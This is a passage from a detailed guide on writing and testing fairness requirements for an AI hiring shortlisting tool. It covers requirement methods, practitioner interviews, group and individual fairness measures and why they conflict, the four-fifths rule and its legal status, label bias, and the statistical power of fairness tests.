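| Owner | The head of engineering for the log; the employer's head of recruitment for the review | The head of product for the wording; the employer's head of recruitment for sending it |
| If the test fails | The company does not release the tool, or the employer does not use it until the review works. | The company rewrites the notice and tries it on new readers. |

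The planted errors catch a reviewer who approves whatever the tool decided. The limit on reversing sound rejections prevents a reviewer from passing by granting every appeal. The reconstruction requires a log of the tool's version, the score, the cut-off and the main factors behind the score. The log also needs a retention period. Boufaied and colleagues recommend an audit trail that goes back further, to data preparation and model training. They also cite Fair CRISP-DM, a 2022 process model for machine learning projects that includes an appeals process in the plan.

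Asking real readers questions about the notice tests whether it serves the duty's purpose, though this costs more than using a readability formula, which counts the lengths of words and sentences. "We use software to help us choose" would score well on such a formula, but it doesn't tell an applicant how to ask for a review.

### Methods for finding and writing requirements

Several methods promise to help with parts of this work. They differ mainly in what a team has in its hands at the end.

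| Method | What the team does | What it produces | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-based engineering (IEEE 7000) | Works out which values the system could support or damage | Values linked to features of the system | An agreed way to measure how ethical the result is |
| Ethics cards (ECCOLA) | Picks cards with questions and discusses them during development | Notes on the issues and the action taken | Answers, measures and thresholds |
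| User stories | Describes each feature in a sentence from a user's point of view | A list of features in order of priority | People who never use the system, unless someone writes a story for them |
| Co-designed checklists | Works through items that practitioners helped to write | A record of which items the team considered | A way to settle conflicts between values |
| Goal models | Breaks a broad goal into smaller ones in a diagram | A map of goals and how they depend on each other | The last step, from a goal to a testable statement |
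| Assurance cases | Argues from evidence to a claim about the system | A structured argument that others can attack | The requirement itself, which the team must bring |
| Knowledge graph (2025 proposal) | Fills in a template with help from a database of fairness concepts and laws | Machine-readable requirements and design checks | A working tool, since the paper presents only a plan |

IEEE 7000 is a standard from the engineers' association IEEE. In *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) present its method as a single process that combines innovation management, risk management and software engineering. The method's most useful step for a developer is linking a value to a feature. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) applied the method to a career-counselling chatbot, examining its conversations to find which values it undermined and which system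 characteristics were responsible. Spiekermann and Winkler, who advocate the method, say that case studies have tested it.

*ECCOLA* (2020) describes a much lighter method, a deck of 21 cards in eight themes with a game sheet that explains how to use them. The cards contain questions but deliberately no answers, on the grounds that correct answers are rare in ethics. During a task, developers review the cards they have chosen and write down what they did about them. *A Deployment Model to Extend Ethically Aligned AI Implementation Method ECCOLA* (2021) reports early evidence that developers and product managers paid more attention to ethics with the cards, even when nobody enforced their use. This is a modest result, and *Governance of Ethical and Trustworthy AI Systems* (2021) noted that nobody had yet studied ECCOLA beyond its own development and validation.

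The best-known fairness checklist came from Microsoft Research, where Michael Madaio, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, Luke Stark and Hanna Wallach wrote it with practitioners. They asked how teams handled fairness problems, what they wanted or feared from a checklist, and how it might fit into their organisations. A summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* stresses that they recognised a procedure alone cannot resolve conflicts between values. For example, a team can use a checklist to confirm that it has chosen a fairness measure, but not to decide which one to choose.

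Assurance cases come from safety engineering, where a company must convince an outsider that an aircraft or control system is safe enough for a particular use. An assurance case consists of a claim, evidence for it and an argument that connects the two. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) and *Fair by design* (2024) extend the method to ethics and fairness. For the shortlisting tool, the claim might be that it does not disadvantage women who apply for office jobs in Germany. The test result on 1,000 past applicants would be evidence, and the team would have to explain why future applicants will resemble them. Writing out the argument often exposes a weak point, because a good test result can still fail to support the claim.

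*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) offers a reusable template for such arguments and applies it to an imaginary robot taxi service. The template is meant for people who want to challenge a claim as well as those making one. *E-LENS* (2025) adds that the evidence must be specific to the ethical requirement. Neither template helps a team whose requirement is still as vague as "be fair".

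Ramadan and colleagues address this gap. They observe that goal models leave fairness requirements subjective and uncertain because the requirements stay at the level of goals. They propose a knowledge graph with one part for general fairness concepts and legal rules and another for knowledge of a particular field. One tool would then help an engineer fill in the blanks in a standard sentence. A second would check the design before anyone tested the model. For example, if a loan system sent applicants with incomes above 5,000 to one model and everyone else to another, and income was a proxy for age, the tool would flag the split. This would be useful, but the graph would first need good legal and practical knowledge, which companies lack.

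Most of these methods help a team find harms at the start or defend a result at the end. They give less help with writing the testable requirement in between. Habiba and colleagues found a similar gap when they reviewed 126 studies of requirements work for AI. Most practices concerned eliciting and analysing requirements, while specifying them was among the most common difficulties. A small company could reasonably use cards or a checklist to find harms, a table like the one above to write requirements, and a short assurance case for the release decision.

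### What practitioners say they do

Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had worked on AI projects in 23 countries, and the answers suggest that few teams get as far as a written fairness requirement. Only 3 of the 26 described turning fairness concerns into requirements by quantifying them or writing them into development documents. Ten started from the data instead, for instance by noticing an imbalance and making its correction the requirement. Eleven recorded fairness requirements on shared platforms such as Jira or Google Drive, but 10 said their organisation had no official documentation of them.

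The most systematic participant was a data science manager with nine years' experience, whose team discussed fairness in planning meetings and broke down results by gender, age and region. Even he said that "unless fairness was explicitly framed as a product requirement, it would be deprioritized". A software developer had never faced a conflict between fairness and new features, because "we didn't have a requirement for fairness, so there wasn't a trade off". Sixteen of the 26 participants left fairness out of the decision when it competed with performance, usability or deadlines.

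Interviews like these can show which practices exist and how people explain what they do, but not how common a practice is across the industry or what a company's files contain. The researchers did not check the answers against other sources, and no participant agreed to a follow-up. Most participants worked in teams of 4 to 12 people, and none listed recruitment as their field. Several worked on satellite images, wireless networks or similar subjects, where a missing fairness document may matter little.

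People tend to exaggerate their good behaviour when talking to researchers, so the admissions are probably more reliable than the claims of good practice. They may also under-report it, since an engineer may not know about a document that the legal department keeps. How researchers recruit and question people also affects the answers. Boufaied and colleagues left fairness out of their recruitment messages, to avoid attracting enthusiasts, and explained the term to participants who did not know it. In *Navigating Fairness*, Pant, Hoda and colleagues (2024) interviewed 22 practitioners, accepting only people who had met fairness problems at work, and gave them no definition. Boufaied's approach gives a better picture of ordinary developers, while Pant and Hoda's better shows what experienced people mean by the word.

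The gray literature that practitioners read offers little help with writing requirements. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed the first 100 results from each of four web searches in July 2025 and extracted 686 relevant passages from the sources they kept. All four searches included the word "requirement" or "specification", yet only about 7 percent of the passages on managing fairness during development concerned requirements and policy. Passages that defined fairness seldom explained how a team should handle it. A developer who searches for help will therefore find definitions and debiasing techniques on separate pages, with little to connect them.

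### Whether the make-up of the team matters

If finding harms depends on imagination and experience, a more varied team might do it better. Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*. They gave 27 pairs of software engineering students 24 user stories for a bank's loan system. Eight stories promoted fairness, such as one about considering other evidence for customers with a short credit history. Eight threatened it, such as one about giving extra scrutiny to applicants from poor neighbourhoods. The other eight were neutral. Each pair spent about an hour rating the stories from 1 (do not implement) to 4 (high priority).

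The researchers compared 13 pairs in which at least one student identified as LGBTQIA+ with 14 pairs in which neither did.

| Average per pair | LGBTQ-diverse pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful stories rejected, out of 8 | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Helpful stories given top priority, out of 8 | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Both kinds of good decision, out of 16 | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Clear mistakes (harmful story rated 4 or helpful story rated 1), out of 16 | 2.15 | 2.29 |

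The title overstates these results. The overall difference is less than half a story out of 16, and the other pairs did better at promoting helpful features. The researchers ran no significance tests because the sample was too small. After the sessions, they chose sexual orientation as the dimension to study, partly because it split the pairs into groups of similar size. The students worked in random pairs, but nobody assigned the pairs to be diverse or not, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The larger gap in rejecting harmful stories is worth a follow-up study with professionals. For now, the experiment is weak evidence that diverse teams write fairer requirements, though companies have other good reasons to hire widely.

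In both groups, pairs rejected about half or more of the harmful stories but gave top priority to only about a quarter or fewer of the helpful ones. Most of the helpful stories ended up in the middle of the list, where a team can easily drop them to meet a deadline. If companies do the same, a review button or a clear notice is safer as a condition of release than as one more feature on the list.

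### How the step goes wrong

Vague wording is the most familiar failure. Ramadan and colleagues point out that, in the rule about treating loan applicants fairly whatever their financial background, "treated fairly" could refer to approval rates or wrongful rejections. "Financial background" could include employment history or address as well as income, and any of these may stand in for a protected attribute. The rule also doesn't account for American credit law. Phrases such as "minimise bias" and "where possible" are too vague to test, because no result could violate them.

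A requirement can also be precise without addressing fairness to people. As an example of a fairness requirement, one interviewee who worked on smart-city applications said that a model "shall consistently predict the traffic level across all road types". An engineer could test that, but it compares roads rather than people. To make it a fairness requirement, the team would have to ask who lives or travels on the roads where the model performs badly.

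Some teams write the requirement after they have seen the model's results. A team may discover only during testing that its tool misreads foreign diplomas, and it can reasonably write a requirement in response. But it should not use the same results to show that the tool meets that requirement. Another participant described rephrasing fairness questions to a chatbot many times and picking the wordings on which it reacted least to sensitive attributes. If those wordings became the test, the team would have kept only the questions that its product passed. A team that changes a requirement should date the change, give a reason and test again on data it has not yet used.

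When no one is responsible for a requirement, a failure to meet it tends to go unaddressed. Suppose the shortlisting tool misses its threshold a week before launch. The engineer tells a project manager, who assumes that the legal department will object if it matters. But the legal department never sees the result, so the tool goes on sale without anyone having decided that it should.

The hardest failure to notice is a test that measures something other than the harm it is meant to prevent. Ramadan and colleagues cite a 2019 study of an algorithm that many American hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. The algorithm used the cost of past care to estimate medical need, and it underestimated how ill Black patients were compared with equally sick white patients. A team that checked only how well it predicted costs could have missed the problem. Similarly, if the requirement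 for the shortlisting tool counts women on the shortlist, a developer can meet it by adding women below the point where recruiters stop reading. The record above begins with the harm so that a reviewer can compare the measure with it and check whether passing the test still means that qualified women reach the recruiter.

### Whether ethics can be written as requirements

Some critics would call it a mistake to turn fairness into a testable requirement. Fairness depends on context and people reasonably disagree about it, so any testable requirement leaves something out, and a team that has one may stop thinking about what it omits. Ramadan and colleagues favour precise requirements but warn that developers who overlook the context can fall into a "formalism trap". Spiekermann and Winkler (2020), in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, likewise list the difficulty of measuring how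 ethical a system is among their method's open problems.

The critics are right that passing a test does not make a tool fair. But a company that refuses to write a requirement still determines how many women reach the recruiter when it picks a cut-off score, decides which past applicants to learn from and ships the product. A written requirement lets a colleague, a regulator or a rejected applicant see what the company chose and argue with it. That is a good reason to write one, as long as the company treats it as a minimum and lets people reopen it.

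The objection is stronger for some decisions than others. No requirement for the shortlisting tool can settle whether an employer should rank people by predicted suitability at all. If the team lists a harm that no threshold would make acceptable, it should leave the feature out rather than look for a measure the feature can pass.

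## Choosing a fairness measure and a threshold

The example requirement still needs a measure (BLANK A) and a threshold (BLANK B). The table below gives the shortlisting tool's results on the 1,000 past applicants. For now, we assume that the label "qualified" in the company's records is accurate.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 240 | 84 |
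| Qualified but rejected | 60 | 36 |
| Unqualified but shortlisted | 60 | 28 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 240 | 252 |
| Base rate: qualified, as a share of applicants | 50% | 30% |
| Selection rate: shortlisted, as a share of applicants | 50% | 28% |
| True positive rate: shortlisted, as a share of the qualified | 80% | 70% |
| False positive rate: shortlisted, as a share of the unqualified | 20% | 10% |
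| Precision: qualified, as a share of the shortlisted | 80% | 75% |

The impact ratio (the women's selection rate divided by the men's) is 0.56. If the company allowed a gap of five percentage points, the tool would pass on precision and fail on true positive rates.

### Measures that compare groups

In the formulas below, P is a probability, which in practice means a share of the people tested, and the vertical bar means "among".

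*Equal selection rates*, which researchers call demographic parity or statistical parity, require that

P(shortlisted | women) = P(shortlisted | men)

The moral idea behind this measure is that each group should get opportunities in proportion to its share of the applicants. The measure is the closest to disparate impact law, which also starts from unequal outcomes. It doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of who was qualified, so it suits cases where those judgements are missing or suspect. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections. A company could satisfy the measure by picking qualified men and choosing women at random, which may happen without bad intent if it has little data on women. The measure also rules out a perfect tool when base rates differ, as they do here. Shortlisting exactly the 420 qualified applicants would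 mean selecting 50 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women.

Pooled selection rates can mislead as well. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a smaller share of women than of men to graduate study, although most departments showed no such gap. Women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) notes that demographic parity is vulnerable to it. The same could happen in hiring. Suppose an employer shortlists 60 percent of both men and women who apply for office jobs, and 20 percent of both for research jobs. If 70 percent of the men but only 30 percent of the women apply for office jobs, the pooled rates are 48 percent for men and 32 percent for women. The employer should compare rates for each type of vacancy as well as overall.

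*Equal true positive rates*, or equal opportunity, require that

P(shortlisted | qualified women) = P(shortlisted | qualified men)

Equal opportunity requires that qualified people have the same chance of being selected, whichever group they belong to. It suits decisions where the main harm is overlooking someone who qualifies, provided that the records of who qualifies are reliable. But it places no limit on how the tool treats unqualified people, so a tool could pass even if it shortlisted every unqualified man and no unqualified woman.

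*Equalised odds* add a condition on false positives:

P(shortlisted | unqualified women) = P(shortlisted | unqualified men)

When both conditions hold, qualified men and women have the same chances, and so do unqualified men and women. Equalised odds matter most where a false positive hurts somebody, as when a bank wrongly flags a customer for fraud. Hardt and colleagues argue that both their measures move the burden of uncertainty from the group to the decision maker. If the tool is bad at recognising qualified women, the company has to find better information about them or accept worse results on men.

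*Equal precision*, or predictive parity, looks at the shortlist from the recruiter's side:

P(qualified | shortlisted women) = P(qualified | shortlisted men)

Shortlisted candidates should be equally likely to be qualified, whatever group they belong to. If shortlisted women turned out to be unqualified more often than shortlisted men, recruiters would learn to take them less seriously. But precision, the share of shortlisted candidates who are qualified, leaves out everyone the tool rejects. A tool that picked one obviously qualified woman and rejected the other 119 would have a precision of 100 percent for women.

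*Calibration* applies the same idea to scores. For every score s,

P(qualified | women with score s) = P(qualified | men with score s)

For calibration, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) also requires each score to equal the share of people with that score who are qualified, so that 70 percent of the women and 70 percent of the men who score 0.7 are qualified. Calibration suits tools that show scores to a person who then decides. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) treats equal precision as a consequence of calibration, but calibration guarantees equal precision only if the selected people in each group have the same mix of scores. With a cut-off of 0.6, if most shortlisted men score about 0.9 and most shortlisted women about 0.65, a perfectly calibrated tool will have much lower precision for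 women. A company that cares about both calibration and equal precision should therefore test for each.

### Measures that compare individuals

All of these measures are based on averages, so they allow a tool to treat two very similar applicants differently. Nepomuceno and Petrillo found that software research has focused mostly on group measures and less on individual ones.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed *individual fairness*, the rule that similar people should receive similar treatment. For any two applicants x and y,

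D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much applicants x and y differ in ways that matter for the job. M(x) gives the tool's probabilities of shortlisting and rejecting x, and D measures how far apart the two applicants' probabilities are. If two nurses differ by 0.1, their chances of being shortlisted may differ by at most 10 percentage points. An ordinary cut-off score breaks this rule because it shortlists everyone just above it and rejects everyone just below it. A tool that followed the rule would have to run something like a lottery among borderline applicants.

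Individual fairness requires that similar people be treated similarly, a principle that *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) links to Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency. Applying it requires a metric for how similar two people are, which is hard to define. For a hiring tool, someone would have to decide how many years of experience make up for a missing degree, and do the same for every other difference between two CVs. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) warns that writing down a suitable metric could be completely infeasible for a large population. Individual fairness therefore works best where experts already agree on which cases are alike.

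*Counterfactual fairness* asks whether a person would have received the same decision if he or she had belonged to another group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define it roughly as follows, where Ŷ is the decision, A is the protected attribute and X is everything else in the application:

P(Ŷ = y if A were a | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ = y if A were a′ | X = x, A = a)

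To test for counterfactual fairness, the company needs a causal model of how sex shapes a CV. Changing "female" to "male" on the form is not enough, because if the applicant had been a man, he might also have had no career break and played a different sport. Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. Members of one race also like red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else, so the insurer overcharges them without using race. The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to use only information that the protected attribute does not influence, but a CV contains very little of that.

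Counterfactual fairness expresses the legal idea that nobody should lose out because of a protected attribute, and it is useful for thinking about a suspected proxy. It is much weaker as a release test, because the result depends on a causal model that the data alone can't confirm. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that someone must first choose which imaginary worlds count. Researchers also dispute whether the definition adds much to demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) equates the two, and *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects that. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* proves the narrower result that counterfactual fairness implies equal selection rates in a model of the Berkeley admissions without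 hidden common causes.

### Why a tool cannot satisfy all of them

The conflict between the group measures follows from arithmetic. Take a group of n applicants with base rate p. The group contains p × n qualified people, and the tool shortlists TPR × p × n of them, where TPR is the true positive rate. If PPV is the precision, the shortlist contains (1−PPV)/PPV unqualified people for every qualified one. Multiplying the two gives the number of unqualified people on the shortlist. Dividing that by all the unqualified people in the group, (1−p) × n, gives the false positive rate:

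FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

For men, this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. For women, it is 0.43 × 0.33 × 0.7 = 0.10. Both match the table.

Now suppose the tool had the same precision and the same true positive rate for both sexes. The last two factors would be equal, so the false positive rates would have to differ by the same ratio as p/(1−p). If both measures were 80 percent, the false positive rate would be 20 percent for men and 8.6 percent for women. While the base rates stay at 50 and 30 percent, a tool can equalize all three measures only if it never shortlists an unqualified person or never shortlists a qualified one.

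Starting from equal error rates leads to the same conflict. If women had the men's error rates, the tool would satisfy equalised odds. It would shortlist 96 of the 120 qualified women and 56 of the 280 unqualified ones, 152 in all. But precision for women would fall to 63 percent, against 80 percent for men, and the impact ratio would still be only 0.76.

Chouldechova derived the formula to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, had reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Defenders of the tool replied that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova's figures, from Broward County in Florida, support both claims. The false positive rate was 45 percent for Black defendants and 23 percent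 for white defendants. Precision, calculated from the formula, was about 62 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants. Because recorded reoffending was 51 percent among Black defendants and 39 percent among white defendants, the error rates had to differ when precision was nearly equal.

Kleinberg and colleagues independently proved a similar theorem for scores, covering calibration and two balance conditions. The balance conditions require that truly positive people have the same average score in each group, and that truly negative people do too. A scoring method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. It can approximately meet all three only if one of those two cases approximately holds. The theorem covers any method of assigning scores, including human judgement, so the company would face the same conflict if it went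 back to recruiters. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend which condition to prioritise.

Kusner and colleagues argue that if base rates differ because of past injustice, a fair system should replace the recorded outcome with the closest substitute that the protected attribute does not influence. The substitute has the same base rate in every group, so the conflict between fairness measures disappears. This is logically sound, but it moves the disagreement into the causal model, where applicants and regulators will find it harder to see.

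### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for selection rates comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for disparate impact. The EEOC's guidance on AI hiring tools, *Title VII and AI* (2023), cites the same guidelines. The shortlisting tool's ratio of 0.56 is far below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold.

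A ratio of 0.8 or higher doesn't guarantee compliance, though companies often treat the rule as a safe harbour. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference in selection rates can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and agencies may discount a larger one based on small numbers. The perfect tool described above would have a ratio of 0.6, but a ratio below 0.8 doesn't by itself prove a violation, because the employer can still show that the job requires the practice.

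The ratio is also easy to manipulate. To reach 0.8, the company could add 48 unqualified women to the shortlist, bringing the total to 160 out of 400. The number of qualified women who reach the recruiter would not change, and barely half of the shortlisted women would be qualified. When nearly everyone passes, the ratio can be high even when rejection rates differ greatly. If a screening step passes 98 percent of men and 90 percent of women, the ratio is 0.92, well above 0.8, but the step rejects women five times as often.

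The rule may soon lose its official status. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions by race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court held that the city of New Haven discriminated when it discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did better. The opinion would let an employer defend a practice merely by showing that it is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, which looks much weaker than the statute's "job related" and "business necessity".

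The opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still lose disparate impact cases, according to Crowell's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). But the EEOC is acting on the same view. Constangy's *The Big Ten* reports that the EEOC submitted a final rule on 3 July 2026 to rescind the guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that withdrawal is close, with the proposal at the White House for review. The impact ratio will stay in use because New York City's bias audits use it.

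*Ricci* shows that the way the company fixes a bad result can itself create legal risk. Hardt and colleagues show how to equalise true positive rates by giving each group its own cut-off score. In hiring, a lower cut-off for women would treat applicants differently because of their sex, and since 1991 American law has expressly forbidden separate cut-offs by sex or race in employment tests. The Court in *Ricci* did allow employers to consider, before they give a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. The company therefore has a good legal reason to look for unfairness during development, when it can still change the tool for everybody.

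### When the label "qualified" is itself biased

True positive rates, false positive rates and precision all depend on the label, so they will understate the harm if past assessors underrated women. Kusner and colleagues give the example of arrest records, which partly reflect where the police patrol. They argue that if people did not have equal opportunity in the training data, enforcing equal opportunity on those data will not remedy the inequality. The same concern applies to hiring records. Sarkar and colleagues cite evidence of hiring discrimination against ethnic minorities in several countries, and of unrecognised stereotypes that may hold back women's academic careers.

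Suppose that 160 of the 400 women were qualified, but the assessors recognised 120 of them. The tool learned from those assessors and shortlisted only 4 of the 40 women they overlooked. It therefore shortlisted 88 of the 160 qualified women, a true positive rate of 55 percent instead of the reported 70. If the company closed the measured gap by shortlisting 96 of the 120 recognised women, the test would show equal rates for women and men, but the real rate for women would be about 63 percent.

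The most serious objection to relying on true positive rates is that the label itself may be biased, and no formula can settle whether it is. The company can ask independent assessors to re-mark a sample of applications with names and other signs of sex removed. It can also compare old ratings with later job performance, though only for people who were hired. Equal selection rates are a useful second measure because they don't depend on the label. If the impact ratio is 0.56, the company should explain why its records show 50 percent of men but only 30 percent of women as qualified. If it can't, it should suspect the label and not yet trust the tool.

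### Groups within groups

An *intersectional* group is defined by a combination of attributes, such as women over 50. An average for all women can hide how this smaller group fares. The 84 qualified women on the shortlist might be 80 of 100 qualified younger women and 4 of 20 qualified women over 50. Younger women would then do as well as men, and the entire shortfall would fall on the older women. Chouldechova gives the same warning about balancing error rates. In the COMPAS data, gaps in false positive rates between Black and white defendants persisted among people with similar criminal records.

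Testing every combination of two sexes, five ethnic groups and three age bands would mean testing 30 groups, with an average of only 14 qualified applicants each in the example data. Ferrara shows that comparing a single measured value with a fixed threshold such as four-fifths leads to false alarms in small groups and missed disparities in large ones. The company should decide beforehand which combinations matter and apply the threshold only to groups large enough to support a conclusion. For a smaller group, a person can read the applications. Reading those of the 16 qualified women over 50 whom the tool rejected would take an afternoon and might show why it rejected them.

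### What people prefer, and who should choose

People affected by a hiring tool may have views about which measure is fair. For *Fairness trade-offs in hiring*, Burda and van Otterloo (2026) wrote 12 plain statements and asked people how far they agreed with them in a hiring scenario. The statements correspond to six definitions of fairness: equal selection rates, equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates, equal precision, individual fairness and leaving out sensitive attributes. The 51 responses showed broad support for leaving out sensitive attributes and for equal error rates, but opinions differed on equal selection rates where base rates are unequal.

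With 51 responses, the study is better evidence that the method works than of what the public thinks. Leaving out sensitive attributes is popular, but it is a poor safeguard because other inputs can act as proxies for them. The company can still respect the preference by keeping sex out of the tool's inputs while using it in the test data. It can't simply adopt every popular principle, because people may support both equal error rates and equal precision without knowing that the two conflict.

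For Dwork and colleagues, the central choice is the similarity metric, which they expect a regulator to impose or a civil rights organisation to propose. They want the metric to be public and open to revision, and the company could pursue its own interests within the limit it sets. Burda and van Otterloo would instead derive requirements from stakeholders' preferences. Puttick and colleagues use value-sensitive design, which combines conceptual, empirical and technical work, to weigh competing values before anyone fixes a measure and threshold. The EU AI Act leaves the choice to the provider.

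The provider knows the tool best but also has the most to gain from a lenient measure, as the five-point gap in precision shows. A regulator could at least require every hiring tool to report the same set of measures, so that buyers could compare products. Until a regulator does, the provider should choose a measure before it sees the results, consult applicants as well as customers, and publish its reasons and the measures it rejected.

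### Filling in the blanks

The record for the example begins with a specific harm, that a qualified woman never reaches the recruiter. The true positive rate for women tracks this harm because it is the share of qualified women who are shortlisted. Precision leaves out the qualified women the tool rejected, and a target for selection rates would fail a perfect tool and give the company a reason to adjust results by sex. There is a stronger case for equalised odds, which also compares false positive rates. An unqualified man is twice as likely as an unqualified woman to be shortlisted here, and because the list is short, he may take a qualified woman's place. The company should therefore report false positive rates too, but its release rule uses the true positive rate because that measures the main harm.

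The threshold is the largest gap that still passes, as distinct from the cut-off score at which the tool shortlists someone. The company sets it at 5 percentage points. No law supplies this number, so the record should state the reasons for it:

- Among 120 qualified women, 5 points means 6 women who would have been on the shortlist if the tool treated them as well as men. The present gap means 12.
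- A threshold of zero would be impossible to prove, because two samples will almost always differ a little by chance.
- The threshold should not allow a larger gap than recruiters produce without the tool. If the company learns that their gap is 3 points, it should tighten the requirement.
- Five points is a modest difference when the men's rate is 80 percent. If it were 10 percent, the same difference would halve women's chances.

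The completed requirement reads, "On version 1.0 of the past-applicant dataset, the true positive rate for women shall be no more than 5 percentage points below that for men at a confidence level of 95 percent, or the company shall not release the tool." The record should also specify the cut-off score, because an employer who changes it changes every rate in the table. There should also be a separate requirement for overall accuracy, because the company could otherwise pass by rejecting 30 more qualified men, which would make both rates 70 percent without helping any women.

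The tool fails because it shortlists 84 of the 120 qualified women, when it would have to shortlist at least 90 even before allowing for sampling error. The company's most useful next step is to read the 36 rejected applications. If many of them contain a career break, it can stop deducting points for employment gaps, for both men and women, and test again on applicants the tool has not yet seen.

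## Testing a model that scores or ranks people

*Fairness testing* means running a system on chosen inputs to find differences in treatment or error that a requirement forbids. The company has already made the central comparison and found that its tool shortlists 80 percent of qualified men but only 70 percent of qualified women. The full test sequence is longer:

1. Check the data and the labels for faults that would spoil the later tests.
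2. Compare groups on held-out data, meaning real applications that played no part in training.
3. Search for discriminatory inputs, which are artificial applications whose result changes when only a protected attribute changes.
4. Decide on release by the rule that the company wrote down beforehand.
5. Repeat the tests after every change to the tool or to the kind of people who apply.

*Fairness Testing* (Chen et al., 2022) surveys 100 papers. Most of the techniques it covers test only the model, and Chen et al. knew of no work on fairness faults in the ordinary software around it, such as data storage and user interfaces. An engineer should therefore also upload test CVs the way an applicant would and look at the list the recruiter sees.

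### Checking the data and the labels

Simple counts reveal many faults. If the tool fails to read 2 percent of men's CVs and 6 percent of women's, the company should fix the file reader before it studies the model. The company should also look for duplicates, because someone who applied three times may appear in both the training and test data, which will make the tool look better than it is.

Chen et al. also describe checks for label bias, where something irrelevant has influenced the label, and for selection bias, where the label has an unexpected link to a protected attribute. In the example, the engineer can compare assessors. If one called 45 percent of women qualified and another only 15 percent for similar vacancies, the label depends heavily on the assessor.

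### What a 10-point gap proves

The gap in true positive rates comes from 300 qualified men and 120 qualified women. Another 420 people would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary from sample to sample:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 300 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 120) = 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points

A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured gap, so it runs from about 0.6 to 19.4 points. The tool fails the 5-point requirement both on the measured gap and under the release rule, which requires the whole interval to be below 5. But the interval is so wide that the true gap could be 2 points, which would be acceptable, or 18, which would be very serious.

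*Power* is the probability that a test will detect a real gap, and researchers usually aim for 80 percent. With its sample, the company had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting a true 10-point gap. The table shows how many people it would need for 80 percent power, assuming equal numbers of qualified men and women.

| True positive rates to tell apart | Qualified people in each group | Female applicants, if 30 percent are qualified |
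|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | about 81 | about 270 |
| 80% and 70% | about 293 | about 980 |
| 80% and 75% | about 1,094 | about 3,650 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times the sample. The number of qualified people in the smaller group matters more than the number of applicants. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) also stresses this limit in its tests of an audit procedure on synthetic medical data. *Access Denied* (2025), a study of what outside auditors need, puts the minimum at several hundred data points per group, even with the best-quality data.

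Proving that the tool passes takes even more people. Even if the company repaired the tool so that it shortlisted exactly 80 percent of both qualified men and qualified women in the present sample, the interval would still reach 8.5 points and the tool would fail again. The company needs about 1,005 qualified people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of passing when the true gap is zero, which means sampling roughly 3,350 women and 2,010 men. With a 10-point threshold, it would need a quarter as many. The company should choose the threshold and the sample size together, before it collects the data.

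This strict rule deliberately counts inconclusive results against the vendor. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) reports a violation only when the data rule out a gap of zero. That standard makes sense for someone about to accuse a company of discrimination, but it would be a poor release rule because a vendor could pass by testing very few women. Roy and colleagues point out that an audit can find no disparity because none exists, because it examined the wrong features, or because the group was too small, and the printed result looks the same in each case.

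### Small and intersectional groups

The 30 groups formed by sex, ethnicity and age have only 14 qualified applicants each on average. A true positive rate of 70 percent measured on 14 people has a margin of error of about 24 points, so the test could not distinguish a 10-point gap from chance. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses the term "resolution limit" for the point at which statistical uncertainty exceeds the disparity being measured.

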